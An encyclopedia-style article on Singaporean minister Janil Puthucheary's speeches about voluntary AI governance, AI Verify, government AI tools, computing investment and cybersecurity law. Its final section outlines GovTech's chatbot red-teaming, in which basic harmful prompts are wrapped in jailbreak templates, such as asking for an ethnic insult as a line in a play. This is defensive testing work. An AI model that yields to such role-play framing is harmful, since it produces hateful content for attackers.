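# Janil Puthucheary's speeches on AI governance, trust and online harms in Singapore

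## Puthucheary's offices and whom he spoke for

Janil Puthucheary is a Singaporean politician and paediatrician. He has sat in Parliament for the governing People's Action Party (PAP) since 2011 and has been its whip since 2019. From January 2016 to May 2025 he held junior ministerial posts in the ministry responsible for digital policy, called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 2024 and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) since then. He served under Yaacob Ibrahim until 2018, S. Iswaran until 2021, and then Josephine Teo. In those years he spoke to Parliament and to industry about how businesses should use artificial intelligence, how the government used it in its services, and what the state would do about falsehoods and abuse online.

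Puthucheary's first career was in children's intensive care. According to WISH's *Dr. Janil Puthucheary* (2020), a biography on the website of a Qatari health summit, he was a senior consultant and head of paediatric specialties at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore, and an associate professor at the Duke-NUS medical school. From 2020 he held the digital post alongside one in the health ministry.

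### Nine years in the digital ministry

| Period | Rank | Ministries |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to April 2017 | Minister of State | Communications and Information; Education |
| May 2017 to April 2018 | Senior Minister of State | Communications and Information; Education |
| May 2018 to July 2020 | Senior Minister of State | Communications and Information; Transport |
| July 2020 to May 2025 | Senior Minister of State | Communications and Information (later Digital Development and Information); Health |
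| From 23 May 2025 | Senior Minister of State | Education; Sustainability and the Environment |

These dates follow the official profile, the Parliament of Singapore's *Dr Janil Puthucheary*, except in one place. Puthucheary served in the communications ministry without a break for a little over nine years, but for the twelve months from May 2017 the profile has an entry for Education and none for the communications ministry. When the Prime Minister's Office announced his promotion to Senior Minister of State in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (Apr 2017)* (2017), it said that he and the others promoted with him would stay in their current ministries, and it listed him under both Education and communications. In *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (Apr 2018)* (2018), it announced that he would "continue" in the communications ministry while giving up Education for Transport.

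His responsibilities inside the ministry changed more than his title did. In 2016, the Prime Minister's Office recorded in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (Aug 2016)* (2016) that he was assisting Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, with the Smart Nation Project Office. Smart Nation is a government programme begun in 2014 to bring digital technology into public services and daily life. From May 2017 he had charge of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the state, as the trade publication GovInsider reported in *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office*. The agency was to report to the Prime Minister's Office as part of a new Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, whose work included a digital identity framework, a national platform for sensors and, together with the central bank,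 electronic payments. Although he was "Minister in charge" of GovTech, his rank was still that of a junior minister.

In 2018 he also took over cyber security from Yaacob Ibrahim, but by the time of the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (April 2021)* (2021), Teo had responsibility for Smart Nation and cyber security, and Puthucheary for GovTech alone. So when he spoke about the government's own software, he was describing the work of an agency in his charge, while on guidance for business or harmful content he was more often presenting the minister's work.

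After the 2025 general election, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)* (2025) that he would leave the digital and health ministries on 23 May and move to Education and to Sustainability and the Environment. Tan Kiat How, the other Senior Minister of State in the digital ministry, stayed on, and Jasmin Lau, a newcomer, joined as Minister of State.

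### What a Senior Minister of State does

A Senior Minister of State ranks one step below a minister. The Public Service Division's *Who are political appointment holders?* lists the Prime Minister first, followed by the ministers, Senior Ministers of State and Ministers of State, down to parliamentary secretaries. Senior Ministers of State assist a ministry's minister, according to *Minister of State* in the Singaporean Mandarin Database, an official glossary of local terms. The glossary also places them in the Cabinet, but under Article 24 of the Constitution, the Cabinet consists of the Prime Minister and the other ministers. The Prime Minister's Office makes the same distinction when it announces changes to the "Cabinet and other appointments".

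The Cabinet is responsible for all government policies, according to a Parliament of Singapore brochure on how Parliament works. Puthucheary could explain a policy, defend it and answer for its details, and he may well have helped shape it, but the final responsibility lay with people above him. A speech in which he announces a measure is therefore good evidence that the government had adopted it, but not that the idea was his.

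Puthucheary also became the party's whip on 6 June 2019, succeeding Chan Chun Sing (People's Action Party, 2019), and kept the post when he changed ministries in 2025. The whip lists the members who will speak on each item of business and estimates how long they will need. He also ensures that they vote by the party's line, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Government Party Whip*, though he may occasionally "lift the whip" and let them vote by conscience. Because Puthucheary's duty is to hold his colleagues to an agreed position, he is unlikely to depart from it himself in a prepared speech.

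### The division of work with Josephine Teo

The Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024) lists three junior colleagues of Teo's in the ministry: Puthucheary, Tan Kiat How and Rahayu Mahzam, a Minister of State. The split of the subject among the senior members of this team is clearest in the budget debate of 1 March 2024.

In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2024*, Teo (2024) covered workforce training and AI governance herself. She set a target of 15,000 "AI practitioners", such as data scientists and machine learning engineers, within five years, triple the existing number. She announced guidelines on how personal data law applies to AI systems that make recommendations and decisions. She also described a proposed framework for generative AI, which would build on the Model AI Governance Framework, Singapore's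 voluntary guidance for businesses, and responded to members' concerns about AI displacing workers. She left companies' adoption of AI to Tan, and told the House that "SMS Janil" (Senior Minister of State Janil Puthucheary) would deal with the infrastructure behind AI.

In *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the Committee of Supply Debate 2024*, Puthucheary (2024) then spoke to the House mostly about digital services for citizens: vouchers, health appointments, an anti-scam tool and an AI search engine for government information. He turned to infrastructure in the second half. The government would invest up to S$500 million in high-performance computing for AI, which he hoped would draw further investment from industry. Up to another S$100 million would help network operators offer home broadband at ten gigabits per second, with the upgrade due to be completed by 2026. He also reported that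 more than S$500 million had already been spent on AI research over the previous five years.

Teo also spoke about infrastructure, but she dealt with the law. She promised amendments to the Cybersecurity Act that would extend it to data centres and cloud services, and said that a taskforce was studying a new Digital Infrastructure Act, under which large operators might have to meet higher standards of security and resilience. She also discussed deepfakes and the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which lets ministers order corrections to false statements. So in 2024 the minister covered regulation, while Puthucheary covered building and spending. *COS 2024* (2024), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's overview of the debate, divides the speeches in much the same way, placing Teo's under preserving trust and his under improving Singaporeans' lives.

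This division applied to only one debate. In other years and before other audiences, Puthucheary spoke on AI governance and online harms, subjects for which Teo, or her predecessor, was the responsible minister.

### Budget speeches, parliamentary answers and conference addresses

His statements on digital policy come mainly from three settings, and the setting affects what a statement can show.

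Parliament examines each ministry's spending every year in the Committee of Supply debate. According to *PAP GPCs scrutinise ministries’ budgets and policies during Committee of Supply debate* (2024), an article in the PAP's own magazine, Petir, a committee of Parliament sits for seven or more days after the debate on the Budget statement. Members propose to cut a ministry's estimates by a nominal S$100 so that they can discuss its policies, and nobody expects the ministry to lose the money. Rajah, the Leader of the House, said in *Acknowledgement to the Chair, Budget 2024* (2024) that the whole budget process that year took nine days and close to 70 hours of debate.

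A minister's speech in this debate is therefore partly a set of replies, as Puthucheary's was in 2024. Tin Pei Ling had asked how citizens could help to find problems and design solutions. He replied with Build for Good, a scheme in which volunteers build digital tools, and for which the organisers had collected over 700 problems from the public. He brought up the money for computing in reply to Sharael Taha's question about AI. When Xie Yao Quan asked how the digital economy could use energy more sustainably, he said that data centres would become eligible for an energy efficiency grant. Members' questions have a large influence on what a minister covers, so we can infer little about Puthucheary's view of a subject from its absence in such a speech.

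All five members whom Puthucheary answered by name in 2024 belonged to his own party, while Teo's speech included replies to Pritam Singh and Gerald Giam of the opposition Workers' Party. Puthucheary was therefore describing digital government that day in answer to friendly questions, not defending it under pressure.

Some of its claims need care for the same reason. Jessica Tan had asked whether digitalisation had made people's lives better, and Puthucheary replied that satisfaction with government services rose between 2014 and 2023, from 73 to 83 per cent among citizens and from 69 to 83 per cent among businesses. He then set out the strategies "that we think" had brought this about. He was right to hedge, because the figures cannot by themselves show what caused the rise. He also volunteered a failure, a GovTech prototype called MoneySound that read incoming payments aloud so that stallholders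 in food centres would not have to check a customer's phone. The stallholders disliked it, and the team paused the work after three months. Such an admission is unusual in a budget speech, although the project was small and the story supported his argument that the government should try things quickly and drop what does not work.

Answers to parliamentary questions are narrower. A member asks the minister a question, and the minister or a junior colleague replies for the ministry, either in writing or in the chamber, where members may follow up. The reply usually gives a figure, a legal position or what the ministry is doing, and keeps close to the wording of the question. These answers are probably the best source for the government's position on a particular point on a particular date, but they are less useful for the reasoning behind a policy.

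At conferences, Puthucheary addressed companies, engineers and officials, often to open an event or launch a product. He could choose his themes and develop them at length, so these speeches are the fullest source for how the government justified its approach. They are also the most promotional, because he wanted the audience to take up what he was launching and, unlike in Parliament, no one there had the task of opposing him.

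In all of these settings he spoke as an office holder. He introduced the 2024 speech as an explanation of "MCI's approach towards Digital Government", and "we" throughout it means the ministry or the government. The ministry published the text under his official title. The manner may be his own, and perhaps the choice of examples. After telling members that AI Singapore, a national research programme, was working with a chain of dental clinics on software to detect disease in X-rays, he advised them all to have their teeth checked regularly, "with AI if necessary". The joke sounds like him, but the research funding it illustrates was government policy, and the official speeches don't reveal his private opinion of that policy.

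### The national AI strategies and the agencies

The policies in these speeches belong to a national programme that was already under way. Singapore launched its first National AI Strategy in 2019 and a revised one, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023. Teo told Parliament in March 2024 that the government had committed more than S$1 billion to AI over five years, and that the new strategy aimed, among other things, to create "peaks of excellence" in leading economic sectors. She said Singapore had funded Sea-Lion, a language model trained on Southeast Asian languages, partly to test whether such training was worth the effort, but had avoided competing with the builders of the largest models, which cost far more. She thought the country would gain more by using AI, with whichever model suited the purpose, regardless of where it was developed.

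This helps explain the emphasis in Puthucheary's speeches. A government that expects to rely largely on other people's models has limited say over how developers build them, but much more over how local companies and its own departments use them, and over the computing power and skilled staff available at home.

Several bodies carried out the work:

- The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), under the ministry, regulates and promotes the telecoms, media and digital sectors. It also funds training and had the broadband upgrade in hand.
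- GovTech builds the government's digital services and tests many of them on users.
- The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issues guidance on the data protection law, including the 2024 guidelines on AI.
- The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) runs schemes that help companies to protect their systems.
- The AI Verify Foundation, which the government launched in 2023, brings in companies such as Google, IBM and the Singaporean bank DBS to develop AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems.

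The government added a National AI Council in February 2026, nine months after Puthucheary left the digital ministry. His speeches for the ministry therefore describe the arrangements before the council existed.

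## Voluntary guidance, testing and jobs: speeches of 2022 and 2025

Puthucheary explained why Singapore preferred advice to law in governing AI in two 2022 speeches, at a book launch in May and to a British technology conference in December. The policy dates back to at least March 2020, when the opposition member Leon Perera asked about binding rules for AI and MCI (2020) answered that it had no immediate plans for new laws because the technology was "still nascent".

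### Guidance before strict rules

Puthucheary (2022), in *Launch of ‘Will AI Dictate the Future’ Book*, began with the benefits of AI. He also held the health post by then, and his example was SELENA+, a system that analyses eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, or damage to the retina caused by diabetes. He said that it gave results in seconds with 90 per cent accuracy, and that 20 clinics had it. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret alone because it does not separate missed disease from false alarms. If one patient in ten had the disease, a program that labelled every patient healthy would also be right 90 per cent of the time.

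He chose bias as the risk to discuss. An AI system learns from examples, and if those examples do not represent the people it will assess, it may treat some of them wrongly, which "can cause real harm". He did not connect this to SELENA+, although an eye-scan system trained mostly on scans from one group of patients could well miss more disease in another.

Puthucheary said it was more important "right now" to help people understand the risks and good practice than to "impose strict regulations that might stifle innovation". He added that strict rules could also keep the government from finding out what the benefits were, but said "we are watching this closely".

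He made two arguments. The first, that regulation burdens innovators, is familiar, and he gave no estimate of the burden. The second, about knowledge, is more interesting. A rule written before a technology is in wide use has to target guessed harms, and if a company drops a project because of the rule, there is no evidence of what the project would have achieved. But voluntary guidance also leaves gaps in knowledge, since companies that don't have to report failures will mostly keep them quiet. The second argument should also weaken as experience accumulates, and he did not say how much experience would be enough.

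In *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the techUK Digital Ethics Summit 2022*, delivered in December, Puthucheary (2022) gave companies a commercial reason to take the advice. He said customers would trust them more if they could show that their uses of AI were "explainable, transparent, and fair".

In April 2023 Puthucheary gave another reason for avoiding a general AI law. He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party had asked whether Singapore was reviewing its approach in view of the frameworks proposed in the European Union and China, and then what would protect citizens from scams that used cloned voices. According to the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023), a copy of the official record, Puthucheary objected to the assumption that AI is "one thing". He said it is a group of technologies with different effects in different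 fields, and that the way to deal with AI-assisted scams is through the general work against scams, fraud and cybercrime. This argument is convincing for scams, which are crimes whatever tool is used, but less so for harm caused by a lawful business that uses a poor model in good faith.

### What the Model AI Governance Framework asks of a business

The Personal Data Protection Commission published the Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. MCI (2023) told Parliament that the Framework is meant to turn ethical principles into practices that businesses can carry out. Its two underlying principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric, meaning they should serve people's wellbeing and safety.

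The Framework recommends that a company give named people responsibility for its AI systems, manage its data and models carefully, including by checking for bias, and tell the people affected that it uses AI and give them a way to respond. It also recommends that the company decide how far a human must be involved in each kind of decision, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a shop could reasonably let software recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital would want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis.

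Companies face no penalty if they do none of this. Lai, Lim and colleagues, lawyers at Allen & Gledhill, called the whole regime "entirely advisory and non-binding" in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide* (2024). They also considered it one of the most developed and technically detailed in the world.

### AI Verify: a test and a check on one credit model

The Framework recommended testing but supplied no tools for it. AI Verify was meant to provide them. The IMDA and the data protection commission launched it as a pilot on 25 May 2022. At the book launch that same day, Puthucheary spoke of a testing framework that the government was still developing.

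AI Verify combines technical tests with process checks. In a technical test, software runs the company's model on data and measures the results. In a process check, the company states whether it has taken a certain precaution and has documents to prove it. The 2023 version covered eleven principles, from transparency to environmental wellbeing. Explainability, robustness and fairness had technical tests, while the other eight had only process checks.

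AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) applies the procedure to an invented company. The company's model predicts whether a loan applicant will default, using eight facts, including income, age, gender and race. The robustness test measures the model's accuracy on the original test data, then alters the data slightly to provoke different predictions and measures accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 50 to 26 per cent. The report concludes that the model "may not be robust" and suggests several remedies, including adding noise to the training data.

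One process check for robustness is whether the company has reviewed what could make the system inaccurate and whether the errors could do serious damage. The invented company had not fully done so. Across all the principles, it answered "Yes" to 32 of 85 checks, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The report does not fail the company, but advises it to assess the risk in each omission.

The sample shows how a reader could misunderstand a result. Its summary page gives "3 / 3" for technical tests "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. The fairness test compared how often the model's predictions were wrong for the two genders, and found gaps of four percentage points for one prediction and one point for the other. But the company had selected only gender, so the test did not cover race or age, which the model also used. Similar error rates also don't make a model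 useful, and this one was right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than guessing.

A "Yes" in a process check also shows only that a document exists. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows either the company itself or an independent assessor to do the check. Puthucheary told the techUK audience that AI Verify was a "practical and objective approach". The measurements are objective enough, but the company chooses much of what to measure and decides whether a gap is acceptable.

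### Privacy technologies, certificates and labels

The techUK speech was about trust in digital products generally, and AI was only part of it. Puthucheary described privacy-enhancing technologies as tools that let companies extract value from data without exposing it. He used banks as an example. A fraudster may spread transactions over several banks so that none of them sees the pattern. The banks could train a better model to detect fraud if they pooled their data, but they must protect their customers' identities and finances. In federated learning, one of these technologies, each bank trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model. In 2022 the government opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, for companies that wanted to try such methods.

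He recommended the Cross Border Privacy Rules, a certification system among Asia-Pacific economies, for data that crosses borders. Privacy laws differ among these economies, and certification lets a company show that it meets a common standard. Singapore was a founding member of a forum to extend the system worldwide, and was also working on a direct agreement with Britain. Singapore and Germany had agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels, which rate the security of smart devices, so that manufacturers could enter both markets more easily.

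Puthucheary did not discuss how the labels and certificates differ from AI Verify. A public authority issues the rating on a cybersecurity label, whereas an AI Verify report may contain little beyond the company's account of itself. He did present AI Verify as unfinished, calling it a "minimum viable product", and invited other organisations to help develop it.

### Uptake, enforcement and remedies

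Too few companies may follow voluntary rules. The figures Puthucheary gave were small, and one was wrong at first. In the official record of April 2023, he says that AI Verify had attracted the interest of "over 500 companies", and a note points to a later correction. The ministry's text of the answer, MCI (2023), gives the figure as "over 50", as does Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). Companies that were interested also did not necessarily use it. He named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as companies that had adopted the Framework, but these are large firms with reputations to protect and staff for such work, and probably not the ones that most needed advice.

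Jean See, a nominated member of Parliament, asked in November 2023 how the government would get platform companies to join the AI Verify Foundation. In its reply, MCI (2023) described the tools and said that unions could use AI Verify as a basis for talking to employers about AI. It named one early adopter, the online recruitment service XOPA.ai, but gave no plan or target for enrolment.

MPs, including some from his own party, have pressed harder on enforcement since he left the ministry. Cai Yinzhou of the PAP asked in February 2026 how the government would audit AI models for compliance with the Framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were "still developing" and described no audit. In May, Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party asked what would lead the government to turn the newer framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, into enforceable standards for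 high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) promised to monitor how each sector used agents and adjust the framework, but did not say what would lead to enforceable standards.

The government gave its fullest answer on 7 July 2026, to Alex Yeo, also of the PAP. According to MDDI (2026), the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may do and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry cited the law against manipulated images of election candidates as a case where existing measures had fallen short and Parliament had acted. It also argued that guidelines that are not binding at first give regulators useful feedback for later policy. These criteria are sensible, and the election law shows that the government will legislate when it sees a specific danger. But a company could not work out from the criteria when its own system would come under binding rules.

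See had also asked for a channel for consumers to report irresponsible uses of AI. The ministry preferred existing channels: the manpower ministry or the fair employment alliance for discrimination at work, and the central bank for banking and insurance. In May 2026, MDDI (2026) added that courts could apply ordinary contract and negligence law to harm from language models, while the government studied whether gaps remained.

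Existing law is a better reply to concerns about remedies than to concerns about enforcement, because a right to complain or sue does not depend on whether a company adopted the Framework. In practice, though, an applicant whom the sample credit model wrongly rejected might never learn that a model was involved, let alone that small changes in the data could halve its accuracy. The Framework recommends that companies disclose such use but does not require it.

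On 9 May 2023, the ministry answered a question from Tan Wu Meng, who had mentioned ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked how the government would promote AI that responds "in a manner consistent with human values". Neither the text from MCI (2023) nor Teo's later list of such answers in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government’s Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) names the speaker, so the answer is evidence of the ministry's position but not of Puthucheary's words. It relied on the Framework, AI Verify, planned data guidelines and rules for public officers who draft with such tools. But AI Verify could not test generative AI at the time, as Lai and colleagues note, so it was of no direct use for the systems Tan had named.

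### The voluntary approach in 2026

AI Verify Foundation has since closed that gap by extending its *AI Verify Testing Framework* to generative AI applications. It has also matched the framework's checks to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, so that companies need not do the same work twice. In April 2026 the IMDA and the trade agency Enterprise Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, as AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports. The government has also planned to accredit companies that test AI systems, according to Legal 500, a guide for lawyers. Accreditation would meet part of the objection to self-assessment if companies chose to hire the testers.

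The guidance is still voluntary. A framework for AI agents followed in January 2026, and in July the IMDA issued guidelines for companies to describe their chatbots' abilities, limits and safeguards on a standard information card. MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Google, DBS, OCBC and Singapore Airlines said they would refer to the guidelines. MDDI (2026) repeated the criteria of 7 July when asked in September whether such disclosure would become compulsory for sensitive uses.

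Ministers' language has changed more than the rules have. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, saying that people trust aircraft because of hundreds or even thousands of standards and regulations. She said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time, though the safeguards still required research and testing. In October she said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). In November Jasmin Lau, by then a Senior Minister of State, told Parliament that a national registry of AI agents might eventually be needed, but that for now the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards (AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026)). Puthucheary's approach of guidance first and law later, if necessary, has therefore continued since he left the ministry,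 and so has the reason for it. The ministry called the technology nascent in 2020, technical standards nascent in 2023 and testing standards still developing in 2026. Each statement may well have been true, since AI changed greatly in those years, but the same reasoning could justify waiting indefinitely if the field keeps changing.

### Jobs: from "not an unfounded" fear to human skills

His account of whose jobs were at risk changed more. Ravindran's book argued that AI would do the most harm to people who were reluctant to take up technology and workers who did not know how to use it. At the launch, Puthucheary agreed that the worry about being replaced was "not an unfounded one". His answer was training, through a digital literacy programme that had begun in schools in 2020 and AI Singapore's courses for working adults. On this view, workers could reduce the risk by learning to use the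 tools.

Three years later, and two months into his education post, Puthucheary (2025) chose computer programmers as his first example of disruption. In *Guest-Of-Honour Remarks by Senior Minister of State Janil Puthucheary*, delivered at a symposium at Singapore Management University on 30 July, he said AI could fully generate code "in a fraction of the time it once took". Employers therefore expected even entry-level developers to work faster with AI tools and to understand the field they were writing software for. A programmer now needed all of this "to keep doing the same job". He saw similar changes coming to finance and law.

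He remained optimistic about the number of jobs, saying that earlier waves of technology had created new work in Singapore and that AI would do the same. His only example of a new job was a specialist who checks models for bias. History gives his view some support, but AI may not follow the earlier pattern, and the people who lose work may not be the ones who get the new jobs.

His remedy was also broader than before. Schools were to teach pupils about AI, how to use it and how to learn with it, within existing subjects. All first-year students at the Institute of Technical Education, which offers vocational courses, would take an introductory AI course. For adults, the state agency SkillsFuture Singapore supported more than 1,500 AI-related courses. He also told employers that it was in their own interest to invest in their workers.

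But workers would need more than knowledge of AI, he said, because AI would take over more tasks and their contribution would increasingly be "our human-ness", by which he meant critical thinking, curiosity, communication and collaboration. He had taught medical students, and said the term "soft skills" caused him "an allergic reaction" because doctors need these skills as much as they need science. His example of AI as a teaching aid also came from medicine. Students could practise delivering a baby or examining an eye in a simulation, which would analyse what they did and give each of them specific feedback.

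In the speech, Puthucheary wanted new programmers to start work with knowledge of a particular field, but people have usually learned much of this through the simple tasks that AI now does. His answer was to give students practice with industry tools before they graduate. In its voluntary 2026 framework for AI agents, the government addresses the same problem within companies by asking employers to train staff to keep their foundational skills as agents take over entry-level tasks, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*.

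## AI and resilience in the government's own systems, 2023 to 2025

On 28 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Yip Hon Weng of the PAP asked in Parliament which reports civil servants would still write without such tools, and how the government would check the accuracy of those written with them. Puthucheary (2023) replied for the Prime Minister in *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*. He described Pair, an assistant that the government was building on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It would help officers with parts of their writing, such as summarising long reference material, exploring related ideas and making a text clearer. Several agencies would try it before the government decided how to offer it more widely.

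The government had an agreement with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, to keep its information confidential. Even so, officers would write anything containing "highly confidential or sensitive information" entirely by themselves. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July 2026 that it still matched its safeguards to the sensitivity of the data.

So the secrecy of the information decided what stayed with humans. That rule is sensible for security, but some documents without secrets still need a human author. Ong and Allen (2023), two researchers at Singapore Management University, pointed in *ChatGPT and the public service* to the backlash against a partly ChatGPT-written condolence message about a shooting at an American university.

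Yip asked how the government would validate text produced with Pair. Puthucheary replied that officers who used it were "still directly responsible" for policy decisions and for making sure that documents were relevant, accurate and appropriate. The only other check he described was an evaluation of the pilot.

### Four elements of a government strategy

Puthucheary (2023), in *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)*, told a conference for people who build technology with the government that Pair had about 4,000 registered users by July 2023. He set out four elements of a government AI strategy: products, people, partnerships and governance. He argued that these had to fit together, like the layers of software that a digital service runs on, the "stack" that gave the conference its name.

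The products were Pair, which a GovTech team called Open Government Products had begun about a month after ChatGPT came out, and SupportGoWhere, a website for finding government aid. SupportGoWhere had relied on menus and checkboxes, but the government was now experimenting with letting people describe their problems in ordinary language, so they would not need to know how the schemes were organised. On people, he cited a data literacy programme that had helped more than 90,000 officers. The partnerships gave the government early access to some of OpenAI's new features and to AI services in Google's cloud.

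Puthucheary called governance "perhaps the most important" of the four elements. He said that the government had to balance the opportunities of AI against the risks, with its standards and guidelines as "waypoints", and that caution was part of its role. He did not argue for the ranking at length, but it makes sense because governance is the only element that limits the use of AI, while the others increase it.

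He also said that an application for the public would have to meet "even higher standards" before the government tested even an unfinished version on users. An officer using Pair can read the text before anyone acts on it, but no officer checks a public chatbot's answers first, so its designers have to catch mistakes in advance or filter them out as they occur.

### Computing power without a target

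These tools need computing power. On 26 February 2024, Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party asked whether the government had a target for Singapore's share of the world's total. According to the transcript in the Leader of the Opposition's *Specific Targets for Singapore’s Global Share of Aggregate Computing Power*, Puthucheary said it had none, because the need would depend on the work that companies and the government wanted to process. Jamus Lim, also of the Workers' Party, asked whether the government would at least acquire more graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. Puthucheary said it was "ramping up" but had set no absolute target.

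Four days later he announced an investment of up to S$500 million in high-performance computing, which Puthucheary expected finance, health care, transport and logistics to use. The two statements are consistent, because a budget is not a target for capacity. A share of the world's computing power would be a poor target, since Singapore's share would fall whenever other countries built faster. But Giam had also asked how the government would track its progress, and the stated aim of "sufficient" computing for Singapore's ambitions gives no way to tell whether the money was enough. When Giam asked how students and very small businesses would get access, Puthucheary pointed to training and better jobs from digitalisation, which is a less direct benefit.

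Electricity was a further limit. In *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at ‘Sustainable Data Centres with Google’* (mid-2024), Puthucheary said that data centre capacity could grow only if the centres became more sustainable. GovTech had raised the temperature in one of its data centres by two degrees Celsius, which he said had cut cooling energy by 40 per cent on average. GovTech Singapore's *Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025) puts the savings at "up to" 40 per cent, a weaker claim.

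### Trust as reliability

In his last budget speech for the ministry, on 7 March 2025, Puthucheary said that trust was "at the heart of our Smart Nation efforts" (Puthucheary, *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the Committee of Supply Debate 2025*, 2025). He largely meant that people had to be able to rely on digital services to work and to withstand attack. Many of those services depended on the same data centres and cloud providers. In October 2023, for example, a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted banking for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed (MDDI, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, 2026).

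One response was the Cybersecurity Act, which Parliament had amended in 2024. On 7 May that year, Puthucheary moved the second reading of the amendment bill, the main debate on a bill, for Teo, who was in the United States for United Nations talks on cybersecurity (Puthucheary, 2024, *Opening Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the 2nd Reading of Cybersecurity*). Members passed it the same day, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S’pore amends cyber-security law to boost oversight of national interests, essential services*.

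The original Act of 2018 protected the computer systems behind essential services, and its drafters had physical machines in mind. The amendments extended it to virtual systems in the cloud, to systems that are entirely overseas but have an owner in Singapore, and to temporary systems, such as one for distributing vaccines in a pandemic. The amendments also let the Cyber Security Agency regulate the cloud providers and data centres that Teo had mentioned in March, as well as institutions that hold sensitive information, such as universities. A company that provides an essential service may rely on another firm's system, but it remains responsible for security and must obtain legally binding commitments from that firm.

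Sharael Taha asked about threats from generative AI. In *Closing Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the 2nd Reading of Cybersecurity*, Puthucheary (2024) replied that the agency could require protective measures whatever technology attackers used. He admitted that only giving up digital technology altogether would guarantee security, so the government had to balance security against usability and cost.

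Fires, hardware failures and configuration mistakes also cause outages, and the government planned to address these through a Digital Infrastructure Act, which a taskforce had been studying in 2024. Puthucheary said in the 2025 speech that the government was working towards introducing it "this year". The Act would require major cloud providers and data centres to minimise disruptions, and perhaps to report them. Boo (2026) reported in *S’pore announces plans to tighten data centre rules* that the Act was still only a proposal in February 2026. The ministry did not introduce the bill until September 2026. Parliament passed it on 7 October, with Tan Kiat How speaking for the government.

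The law does what Puthucheary had described. Data centres of at least 10 megawatts, and cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, will need a licence, disaster recovery plans and a procedure for reporting disruptions. According to Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres cross the thresholds, and the maximum fine is S$1 million or 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The law also covers energy efficiency, which Puthucheary had mentioned in 2025 as separate work, and combining the two may have added to the delay.

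Here too the government began with voluntary guidelines, which the IMDA issued shortly before the 2025 speech. Parliament made the main duties compulsory within two years, but it has not done the same for the Model AI Governance Framework. It probably treated the two differently because outages had already caused measurable losses and there were only a few dozen operators to regulate.

Puthucheary also reported that the availability of central systems used by government agencies had risen from 95 to 99.5 per cent in a year, which is equivalent to cutting downtime from about 18 days a year to less than two. He did not name the systems or explain whether the figures included planned maintenance. A service that depended on three systems, each available 99.5 per cent of the time and failing independently, would be available about 98.5 per cent of the time. He said that the more sophisticated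 measures would go to agencies with important services, because resilience costs money.

### One chatbot through Litmus and Sentinel

Puthucheary said that more than half of the public service used Pair and that officers without technical training were building their own tools. In one government competition, finalists had ten minutes to build an event website with AI, and the winner was a firefighter who had just finished a 24-hour shift. Puthucheary had also tried Spaceship, a prototype that turns plain English into working software, and asked it for a portal to restrict the length of MPs' speeches. It put a filter into a spreadsheet, which he jokingly called "the limit of the technology today".

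If many more people can build applications, engineers cannot examine each one by hand. GovTech responded with two shared services. Litmus tests an application for faults before release, and Sentinel blocks harmful messages while people use it.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot from which GovTech developed Litmus. If an agency built a chatbot to tell residents which financial help they can apply for, the chatbot would go through much the same steps.

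Testers first decide what an AI system must not do. GovTech's list has three main categories: undesirable content such as hate speech, specialised advice such as medical or legal guidance, and political content, which could make the public service look partisan. Teams can leave out tests that do not fit their system, since an AI biology tutor, for example, has to be able to talk about medicine.

The testers then send the chatbot messages designed to make it misbehave. In the pilot, GovTech put 1,600 basic prompts into templates of the kind attackers use, which produced 33,600 harder ones. A basic prompt might ask for an insult about an ethnic group, and a harder version might ask for the same insult as a line in a play. The testers look only at the answers, as an ordinary user would. Another language model judges whether the chatbot refused, and the safety score is the share of safe answers.

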